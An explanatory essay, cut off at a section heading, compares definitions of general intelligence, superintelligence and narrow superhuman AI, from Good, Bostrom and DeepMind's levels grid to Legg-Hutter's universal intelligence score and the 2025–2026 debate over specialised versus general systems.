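# General intelligence, superintelligence, and superhuman AI in single fields

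## What general intelligence, superintelligence and superhuman skill in one field mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches a typical person across most cognitive tasks, such as writing, planning, calculating or learning a new job. Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds people in virtually all fields. People disagree about whether AGI already exists, and superintelligence remains hypothetical. Programs have outperformed the best people in single fields for decades. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess.

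Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build general systems. Some critics of that goal think systems that each work in only one field could provide much of the benefit, such as new drugs and better diagnoses, with less risk. The argument is hard to follow without clear definitions, because "superintelligence" can refer to a machine that outthinks humanity at everything, to a very good medical program or, in US government documents since September 2026, to any AI.

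### Breadth and level

Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level is how well it does each one. A pocket calculator is excellent at arithmetic but has almost no breadth. A bright ten-year-old can do a very wide range of tasks, nearly all at a modest level.

The best-known scheme based on this distinction comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. In *Position*, usually cited as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) drew up a grid with level ("performance") down the side and breadth ("generality") across the top. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the same pair, calling them "depth" and "breadth".

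| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs online |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none when they wrote |
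| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none when they wrote |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none when they wrote |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none when they wrote; a system here would be a superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues' percentiles rank a system only against adults who have the skill in question. A program that writes English is therefore compared with literate, fluent adults, and it is "Competent" if it does at least as well as half of them. "Expert" means roughly the top tenth of practitioners. That is stricter than the everyday sense of expert-level, "as good as a qualified professional", which is probably closer to "Competent".

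Stockfish, a free chess engine, goes in the bottom left cell of the table, for superhuman narrow AI. So does AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, because it does that single task better than the world's top scientists. Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue and AlphaGo (DeepMind's 2016 program for the board game Go) one row higher, at level 4, without explaining why. The reason may be that both programs lost a game in the matches that made them famous.

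Current frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date, are harder to place. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on a few. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged chatbots Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and so rated them level 1 overall. They haven't published a new rating for the models of 2026. The closest substitute is a remark in *From AGI to ASI* by another DeepMind team, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who regard today's models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" to be AGI, which they define as the Competent level. If they are right, even a model that can produce new mathematics is still Emerging overall, the same rating ChatGPT had in 2023.

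A single rating hides the uneven, or "jagged", profile of current systems, which are superhuman at some tasks and below human level at others. Morris and colleagues therefore asked developers to document the full mix of levels for each model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AGI can still be clearly defined as expert level at every task, a standard that current systems haven't met. But unevenness makes progress hard to judge. A system that is better than people in 80 percent of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent.

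Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks count. They expected that a system would have to pass a very high share of any eventual test, but probably not all of it, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Google researchers took up the question again in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

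Another objection is that the grid has only two columns, and this matters more for the choice between specialised and general systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this treatment of generality as a yes-or-no property and proposed five steps of breadth instead. Their criticism seems right. A program that reads mammograms, one that handles all of radiology and one that practises the whole of medicine are all "narrow" next to a general chatbot, but they differ greatly in what it would take to build them and in what could go wrong.

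A system may be capable of a higher level of performance than its users get from it. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, but added that it might be only Competent for most users because they struggle to write instructions that produce its best work.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's definitions

The idea behind the grid's top-level general cell is older than the grid. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

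Popular accounts of Good's machine tend to leave out his definition and give only the consequence he drew from it. Business Today's explainer on superintelligence, for example, describes the machine as one capable of designing machines more intelligent than itself. A program that was superhuman at AI research and hopeless at everything else would fit that description but not Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass humans at all intellectual activities. Whether such a program is possible is an open question, and it matters to anyone who hopes that specialised systems will stay specialised.

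The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern form in 1998, when he defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it more loosely, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller 2025, *AI as IA*). Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone would build a superintelligence and whether it would be conscious.

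Bostrom said explicitly that a chess program is not a superintelligence on that definition, however well it plays. He did allow for "domain-specific" superintelligence, as long as the speaker states the restriction. Erler and Müller use the phrase for systems that vastly surpass people in one area and have no use outside it. Their examples are Deep Blue and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. So Deep Blue is a narrow superintelligence for Erler and Müller, but Morris and colleagues place it one level below superhuman. The classifications differ because "vastly" is imprecise, not because anyone disputes what Deep Blue did.

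Bostrom also described three forms that a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. A person could in principle check a speed superintelligence's work by taking longer over it, but extra time might not help with the work of a quality superintelligence.

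"Artificial general intelligence" is the newer term. Morris and colleagues trace it to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. From 2001, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists as a name for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Legg later co-founded DeepMind and co-authored both the grid and *From AGI to ASI*.

### Whom a superintelligence has to beat

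All these definitions require a machine to outperform people, and the standard has risen over sixty years. Good's machine has to outdo any one person. Bostrom's 1998 version has to outdo the best mind in each field, which is harder because no single person is the best at everything. Level 5 of the grid requires outperforming 100 percent of humans, but still as individuals. Genewein and colleagues require the machine to outperform whole organisations.

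They define AGI as a system about as intelligent as one median person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, so AlphaFold and AlphaGo don't qualify. They compare an ASI to tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform that group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 20,000 experts, the ASI would do better in a year or less than they did with 200,000 person-years of work.

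The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, which would make "better than humans" a moving target. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by first inventing an ASI and then asking it for the answer. Experts with 2010 technology couldn't do that, or at least Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years would not be enough. The researchers also considered defining ASI as a system so capable that adding a large group of people to it makes no difference. They set this aside because the bar could be a good deal higher, and because the definition could wrongly suggest that people would have nothing left to do. Even if people had no thinking left to contribute, somebody would still have to use the system for things that people find worthwhile.

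Nobody can run this contest, so it can't serve as a test, but it does give a sense of scale. Genewein and colleagues compare the imaginary group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, and we know roughly from history what such bodies get done in a decade. Their definition also allows a single ASI to be a collective of millions of copies working in parallel. It therefore covers all three of Bostrom's forms, which is sensible because an AI that runs on ordinary computers can be fast, numerous and clever at once.

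The choice of comparison group matters just as much lower down the scale. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. It also disputes whether even humans are "general" in any formal sense. DeepMind's own terms are inconsistent about the reference point. Genewein and colleagues equate their median person with the grid's "Competent AGI", but the grid's percentiles refer to people who have the skill. The difference is large for a task like reading chest X-rays, which the median radiologist does all day and the median adult can't do at all. A system that matched typical adults across most tasks would be much weaker than one that matched typical practitioners, yet both are called AGI.

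*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects competing definitions of AGI, including an even stricter one that requires a machine to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. That is close to what Bostrom meant by superintelligence. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thinks of AGI as "a moment in time".

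Suppose a company builds a system that matches a qualified professional in every field but doesn't surpass the best professionals in any. Genewein and colleagues think it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI, since no human is a competent surgeon, tax lawyer, structural engineer and translator of Hungarian poetry all at once. On the grid it would be a Competent or an Expert AGI, depending on how good one takes professionals to be, and at least two rows below superintelligence. Bostrom's definition would probably exclude it too, because it doesn't exceed the best people in any domain. But its owner could run a hundred thousand copies day and night, and Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence would then start to apply. On balance, it seems best to place the system between AGI and ASI. It has a breadth of professional skill that no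 person has, but it still wouldn't produce a proof or a drug that the best specialists couldn't have found.

### Doing tasks and learning them

Definitions of general intelligence also divide over whether it consists in being able to do many things or in being able to learn them.

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI by what it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". How the systems acquired their abilities doesn't matter. A collection of separately developed skills would qualify if it covered enough of the economy and ran without much supervision. Morris and colleagues like that the definition focuses on results and that these can be measured in money. But they object that economic value may not capture all of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. They also object that the wording seems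 to require deployment, though law or custom might keep a system out of a job it could do. They think OpenAI's threshold corresponds best to level 4, Exceptional AGI, which is two levels above what most other definitions of AGI require.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed in a 2019 paper to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His measure takes into account the range of tasks, how much knowledge the system started with, how much practice it needed and how far the tasks differ from the practice. He argued that a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or hand-built knowledge, so a high score may reflect that preparation more than the system itself. Murray Shanahan's 2015 definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, also emphasises learning. It describes AGI as AI that isn't specialised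 for particular tasks "but can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human".

A system can be superhuman in one field without being generally intelligent. Stockfish plays chess as well as any human or machine, but nobody can teach it draughts by explaining the rules. AlphaZero is harder to classify. DeepMind applied one learning method to chess, shogi and Go and got a superhuman player of each. Each player is narrow, but the method that produced them is much broader. Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence should be compared with a model's architecture and training procedure, not with the finished model.

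Morris and colleagues count a system as general if it can both perform a wide range of non-physical tasks and learn new skills. They include learning because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use in advance. Physical ability adds to a system's generality, but they don't require it.

If AGI means doing most valuable work, then a large enough collection of specialised programs, with a way to send each job to the right one, could add up to AGI even if nobody had built a general learner. On Chollet's view, the collection would never be AGI, because it would fail at the first unfamiliar task. People who propose many specialised systems as an alternative to AGI usually rely, explicitly or not, on something like Chollet's view.

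### The words in use, 2025 and 2026

Companies have extended "superintelligence" to single fields. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a system for diagnosing difficult published cases under the title "The Path to Medical Superintelligence". The word "medical" satisfies Bostrom's rule about stating the restriction. But the phrase is accurate only if the system far outdoes the best doctors across medicine, which is a much bigger claim than doing well on written cases. Microsoft's system worked by coordinating general-purpose language models, so "medical" described its purpose rather than the breadth of the models inside it.

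In the US Congress, "superintelligence" still refers to something dangerous and hypothetical. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. Neither bill has become law. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the ban would cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The first criterion resembles Bostrom's definition, but it has "most" instead of "virtually all" and omits "greatly", so it could plausibly cover the professional-at-everything system. The second has no breadth requirement, so a system that is superhuman in one sufficiently dangerous field might meet it.

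On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". A week earlier, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had described the plan as a rebranding of AI "with an existing term of art". The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. As paraphrased in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that provision covers any machine-based system that, given goals set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its physical or virtual surroundings. The definition doesn't require any particular level or breadth of ability, so a spam filter meets it.

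The statutory definition could still become narrower. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose statutory wording that reflects the capabilities of today's frontier systems. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that only Congress can change the definition, and that the order leaves open whether the proposal will be made public. News coverage up to 29 November mentioned neither a published proposal nor a new statute.

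On the day of the deadline, Trump complained about a Fox News host who kept saying "artificial" instead of "super intelligence". He announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, would "soon be making that term mandatory", according to Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). Readers should take "super intelligence" in a US government document from late 2026 to mean AI of any kind.

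## Theoretical arguments for and against specialization

Mathematical arguments support the claim that a specialised system outperforms a general one at a task if its design fits that task better. Such a system is also the better choice for a user who needs little else. The arguments don't support the stronger claim, made by some researchers, that a system built for one job must beat a system built for every job. We can't determine from theory whether the specialised systems that people actually build fit their tasks better than general systems do.

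### A score for general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known mathematical definition of general intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned each part of it into mathematics. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, where a reward is a number showing how well the agent is doing. Chess, a maze and a stock market can all be environments in this sense. The Legg-Hutter score is:

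Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate, in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on the computer, so Legg and Hutter fix one "reference machine" in advance.
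- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter had to weight environments because there are infinitely many, and they can't all count equally. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers, but the next is 58, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

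Suppose that only three environments exist, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Score | | 0.200 | 0.525 |

The generalist scores much higher overall, although it never earns more than 0.6 in any environment, because the specialist's one strength is in the environment with the least weight. A user who needs only the third task is still better off with the specialist, which earns 1.0 there. If the third task makes up a share p of the user's work, the specialist earns 0.1 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p on average, which is more than 0.6 when p is above 5/9 (about 56 percent). A user who has both systems can get a combined score of 0.575 by sending the third task to the specialist and everything else to the generalist.

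Legg and Hutter applied the same reasoning to Deep Blue. It does extremely well in one environment and badly in all the others, so its score is very low. They ranked it below a crude learning program that records how well each action has worked after each observation. The program picks the best action 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

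The weights shrink so quickly that nearly all of the score comes from very simple environments. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, chess would have a weight of about 1 in 10^301, and medicine would presumably have an even smaller one. A high score is therefore good evidence of flexibility, but it would hardly help a hospital choose a diagnostic program. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score well, since much of the human brain is set up to process input from the human senses.

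### AIXI and the choice of weights

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and initially gives simpler ones a higher probability. It revises these probabilities after each observation and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

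Genewein and colleagues point out that even AIXI is the best only on average and doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a passenger should prefer a car driven by Google's software to one driven by AIXI, because Google's software starts with a good deal of knowledge about our world and AIXI starts with none. The same software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

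Genewein and colleagues say that, between these extremes, a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI must eventually win as the set grows broader, provided that it has learned from the same training data. With the numbers in the table, a specialist that earns 1.0 on five equally important tasks and 0.1 on everything else ties with the generalist when the user needs nine tasks, including those five, and loses when the user needs more.

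Genewein and colleagues' example of a "more specialised algorithm" is a large transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Compared with AIXI, even general chatbots are specialised. The paper's guarantee also applies to an agent that nobody can build, so it doesn't carry over to the general systems that companies sell.

A deeper difficulty is that the ranking of the same two systems depends on weights that somebody has to choose. A different reference machine might have a very short program for the third environment in the table and a longer one for the first. With weights of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the specialist would win by 0.5375 to 0.525.

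Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be severe without that restriction. They constructed a machine that gives a high probability to an environment in which any departure from a chosen course of action brings zero reward forever. An AIXI built on that machine follows the chosen course, however foolish, unless it expects almost no reward from it. Judged by the original machine, this AIXI can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter also showed that for any computable strategy, even doing nothing, there is a machine that gives it very nearly the top score.

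They called such machines unnatural, and most people would agree, but nobody has found an accepted test for whether a machine is natural. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily each can simulate the others, but found that no stable ranking exists. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor itself, though it supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments.

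As one repair, Genewein and colleagues suggest counting only tasks of current and future human interest. Strictly limiting the tasks this way would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, but it would bring the score much closer to what people care about. People would also have to decide how much each task matters, and a radiologist and a novelist would weigh the tasks differently.

### Are people generalists?

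In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue that AI research should stop aiming for generality. They think human generality, which most definitions of AGI take as their model, is an illusion. In their view, evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed for survival, such as walking and planning, and we don't notice what we can't do. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, who plays far worse than a program that isn't particularly hard to write. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest.

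Carlsen's losses to a computer show that human chess is well below what is possible. But generality is about breadth, and the losses don't show that people can learn only a few kinds of thing. Goldfeder and colleagues' other example, echolocation, is better because some animals can do it and people mostly can't, although people did work out how to build sonar.

LeCun had already publicly called general intelligence "complete BS", according to The Decoder. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in all computable environments. Hassabis argued that brains are general in the sense of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He said the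 same of modern foundation models, according to Particle News, though he accepted that practical systems have to specialise to some extent. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, agreed with Hassabis. In a follow-up quoted in Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*, LeCun said he objected to people using "general" to mean "human level", "because humans are extremely specialised".

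Goldfeder and colleagues replied at more length in their paper. They doubt that brains are close to Turing machines, but say it wouldn't matter if they were, because a person with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

People can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, but the same is true of every finite system. There are 2^1024 rules, or more than 10^308, that turn ten yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Almost none of these rules has any pattern, so a machine would have to store each one as a list of answers. If people are specialised because they cannot cover that space, then so is any machine that anyone ever builds, and the word no longer distinguishes AlphaFold from a chatbot.

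Hassabis's argument is also too weak. A 1980s home computer could compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. People usually take generality to mean how many of the tasks that matter to us a system can learn in a reasonable time, which is a standard between his and LeCun's. Humans do very well on that measure, though far from perfectly.

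The two men agreed more on practical matters. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that both had said, in separate remarks at Davos, that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues then ask whether any definition of AGI makes a good goal for research. They require a goal to be feasible (possible in theory), consistent (anything called general really is general) and assessable (progress can be clearly measured). They reject all seven definitions they list, four for inconsistency, two for infeasibility and one because nobody could assess it.

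Goldfeder and colleagues list the definition from OpenAI's charter twice, so they examined six definitions rather than seven. They credit it once to Morris and colleagues and reject it for inconsistency, and once to OpenAI and reject it because any evaluation would need an ever-growing set of tasks. They note that some definitions fail for several reasons and that they give only one for each, so the two verdicts don't contradict each other.

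Most of the failures depend on how Goldfeder and colleagues read the word "general". They require it to cover far more than people can do, so human abilities don't count as general, and a definition that refers to those abilities fails the consistency test. Few people who talk about AGI use the word that way. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that this is only semantics, and answer that semantics are extremely important when a whole field is choosing its goal. I agree that researchers who equate generality with humanity may try to copy people when they could build something more useful. That is a reason to choose better words, but it doesn't show that specialised systems work better.

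Their criticism of Legg and Hutter's definition is harder to defend. They call it infeasible because no finite system could have strong ability in all computable environments, and they object that it emphasises ability over adaptability. But Legg and Hutter offered a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The score also reflects adaptability, because an agent isn't told which environment it is in and misses rewards if it learns slowly, so its score depends heavily on how quickly it learns.

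Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that the score is hard to assess is better supported. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn it into a practical test and acknowledged that this isn't straightforward, because a computer can approach the true value but not calculate it exactly.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues base their main mathematical argument on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. As Goldfeder and colleagues summarise it, no single learning algorithm or optimisation strategy works best for every problem.

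For example, suppose a program reads the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the last one. Whatever rule it follows, it will be right for exactly four of the eight possible strings, because each opening pair has one string that ends in 0 and one that ends in 1. If all eight strings are equally likely, every rule has the same 50% chance of being right.

Now suppose that 000 and 111 each turn up 30 percent of the time and the other six strings share the remaining 40 percent equally. A program that always repeats the previous digit will be right about 73 percent of the time. It has an advantage because its rule fits the pattern the strings now have.

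Real problems are much more like this uneven case. Objects persist, causes come before effects, and similar patients tend to respond to similar drugs. A learner that assumes such regularities can do well at many tasks. Legg and Hutter gave essentially this answer in 2007, noting that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over environments and that their score doesn't use one. Someone who rejects Occam's razor could still ask why simple environments should get more weight. But the theorem doesn't rule out a system that is good at most of what people need, because those tasks are a small and orderly part of all possible tasks.

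The no free lunch theorem doesn't favour specialised systems over general ones. Averaged over all possible problems, AlphaFold would do no better than guesswork, but it does well on proteins because its design fits them. A general system can succeed in the same way over a wider set of tasks if those tasks have enough in common, and the theorem doesn't limit how wide that set can be.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a developer divides a finite amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. Suppose instead that mastering a task takes 100 units of computing, with 60 going to skills that ten tasks share, such as reading, and 40 to the task itself. Ten specialised systems would need 1,000 units in total, while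 one general system with the same skills would need 60 + 10 × 40, or 460.

A developer with only 100 units should still build a specialised system, because a general one would have just 4 units left for each task after learning the shared skills. The energy argument therefore holds when both developers have the same small budget. In practice their budgets often differ, because a company that sells one model to every industry can usually spend far more on it than a company that sells only to radiologists.

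Goldfeder and colleagues add that planning is intractable in the worst case, and that a system can avoid this by restricting the situations it handles. This is a real advantage of specialisation, but the worst case is a poor guide to ordinary cases. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation than the worst case would require.

### When tasks help or hinder each other

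Researchers use the term "transfer" for the effect of learning one task on performance at another. Goldfeder and colleagues, citing a 2017 review by Sebastian Ruder, argue that transfer can be negative, meaning that training on an extra task makes a system worse at the tasks it already had.

Negative transfer can happen in two ways. A neural network stores what it has learned in a fixed number of adjustable values, so tasks may compete for that limited capacity. Tasks may also conflict directly. Training adjusts each value in small steps to reduce error, and if one task requires raising a value while another requires lowering it, the network may settle on a compromise that suits neither.

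Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on several tasks can also improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure. Their argument therefore depends on which tasks are combined. They conclude that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry, which is easy to accept because those tasks have very little in common. The case for separate systems is much less obvious for reading X-rays and reading the doctors' notes that go with them, because each could help with the other. Competition for network capacity should also matter less as networks get larger, though conflicts between tasks could remain.

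Engineers can also reduce the conflict inside a single system. Some large models send each query to a subset of their parameters, and the subsets come to specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues treat these models as evidence for their view, since the models' breadth comes from many specialised parts. They therefore qualify their prediction, saying that a system that handles both protein folding and laundry won't match a protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization".

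That exception matters because, if one model can contain its own specialists, the benefits of specialisation are no reason to prefer separate products. A company could accept the whole argument and still build general systems. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that none of this makes generality "bad". Anyone who wants separate specialised systems because they seem safer or easier to control needs another argument.

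Proponents of specialization also appeal to biology and economics. They argue that an organism suited to many environments is never ideal for any one of them, and that markets eliminate firms that don't perform well enough. These comparisons make the prediction plausible, but they can't establish it for software. An animal can't enlarge its brain when it moves to a new habitat, whereas a developer can make a model larger. Humans also fit the argument poorly, since they have settled almost every kind of habitat on Earth by learning and making tools.

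AlphaFold is the best practical example for advocates of specialization, because its designers made choices specifically for proteins and achieved a large gain in accuracy. But we can't know how a general system with the same budget and data would have done without comparing the two directly on the same tasks.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's 2019 account of intelligence, but they reject the label "general" and the use of human performance as the benchmark. LeCun later expressed a similar view in a phrase based on the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you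 do when you don't know" (quoted in The Decoder).

Like Chollet's measure, the proposal makes it hard for developers to pass by preparing a system for known tasks. It also suits a world of many specialised products, since one learning method could produce a separate expert for each job, as AlphaZero's did for board games.

But SAI has trouble meeting the tests that Goldfeder and colleagues set. The No Free Lunch theorem is about learning methods, so it applies to adapting at least as much as to performing, and no method can adapt quickly to every possible task. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only tasks that have utility, which is reasonable, but anyone who defines AGI can restrict the tasks in the same way. They also leave "utility" undefined and say the choice of definition is largely separate from their argument, but an evaluator can't choose the test tasks without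 one.

Learning speed is also an ambiguous measure of adaptability. Suppose one system becomes competent at a new job in ten hours and never improves, while another takes a hundred hours and ends up better than any person. Which is more adaptable depends on the skill level the evaluator requires. It also depends on how much each system knew at the start, which Chollet's measure takes into account, unlike a simple measurement of time.

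The name is also misleading if readers take it to mean something more modest than AGI. A system that could quickly learn to beat people at any task they can do would seem very general to most people. Once it had learned enough of those tasks, it would fit Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues would object to the word "general", but that would make their disagreement with Hassabis mostly about words and partly about which methods will work.

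They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which let it simulate what its actions would do. They think today's language models are a poor basis for long tasks because errors accumulate as the output gets longer. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a mistake, the chance of getting 100 steps right is about 37 percent, and for 1,000 steps it is about 0.004 percent. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never corrects one. The argument about accumulating errors concerns how to build AI, and it would apply equally to a language model that had only one job.

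### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI methods that improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on expert knowledge of a field. This might seem to favour general systems, because the expert knowledge that designers once built into specialised programs matters less and less.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but deny that it counts against specialization. They distinguish knowing about a field from concentrating on it. As computing power grows, they expect that developers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but that the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. This seems right as a reading of Sutton's lesson, which is about how to build a system and can be followed whether the system is built for one task or many.

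Genewein and colleagues use the same lesson to argue that more computing might be enough to get from AGI to superintelligence. They reason that if learning and planning are both forms of search, more computing means more search, and more search means more intelligence. But they caution that simply searching harder fails in nearly every realistic field, including chess, and that most breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions and better estimates of which options to explore. Those assumptions can be specific to one field or apply across many, so the need for efficient search doesn't settle how broad a system should be.

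The availability of data may matter more to the case for specialization than either side acknowledges. Extra computing power helps only if a system has something to learn from. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs by playing against itself, so it loses little by ignoring everything outside chess. A program for diagnosing a rare disease can't generate new patients, and it may learn less from the few hundred cases on record than a general model has already learned from the rest of medicine. Specialization should therefore work best in fields where a system can produce its own practice and check its own results.

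## The argument that people could not understand a superintelligence

Many writers on AI believe that people could never understand a superintelligence. If they are right, people would have to rely on such a system's decisions without knowing the reasons for them. But "understand" can mean at least four things. Someone watching Stockfish play chess might be unable to:

- predict its next move;
- follow its reasoning, by retracing the millions of positions it examined;
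- grasp its concepts, such as a pattern that makes the move good but that no chess book has named;
- check its result, by establishing that the move really wins.

A person can fail at one of these and succeed at another. For example, a club chess player who did not foresee a checkmate in two can still confirm it on a board.

People already fail to predict machines that are far from superintelligent, and much of a superintelligence's reasoning would be too long for them to follow. But nobody has shown that it would use concepts people can't learn. People could also check many, though not all, of its results.

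### Fast minds and strange minds

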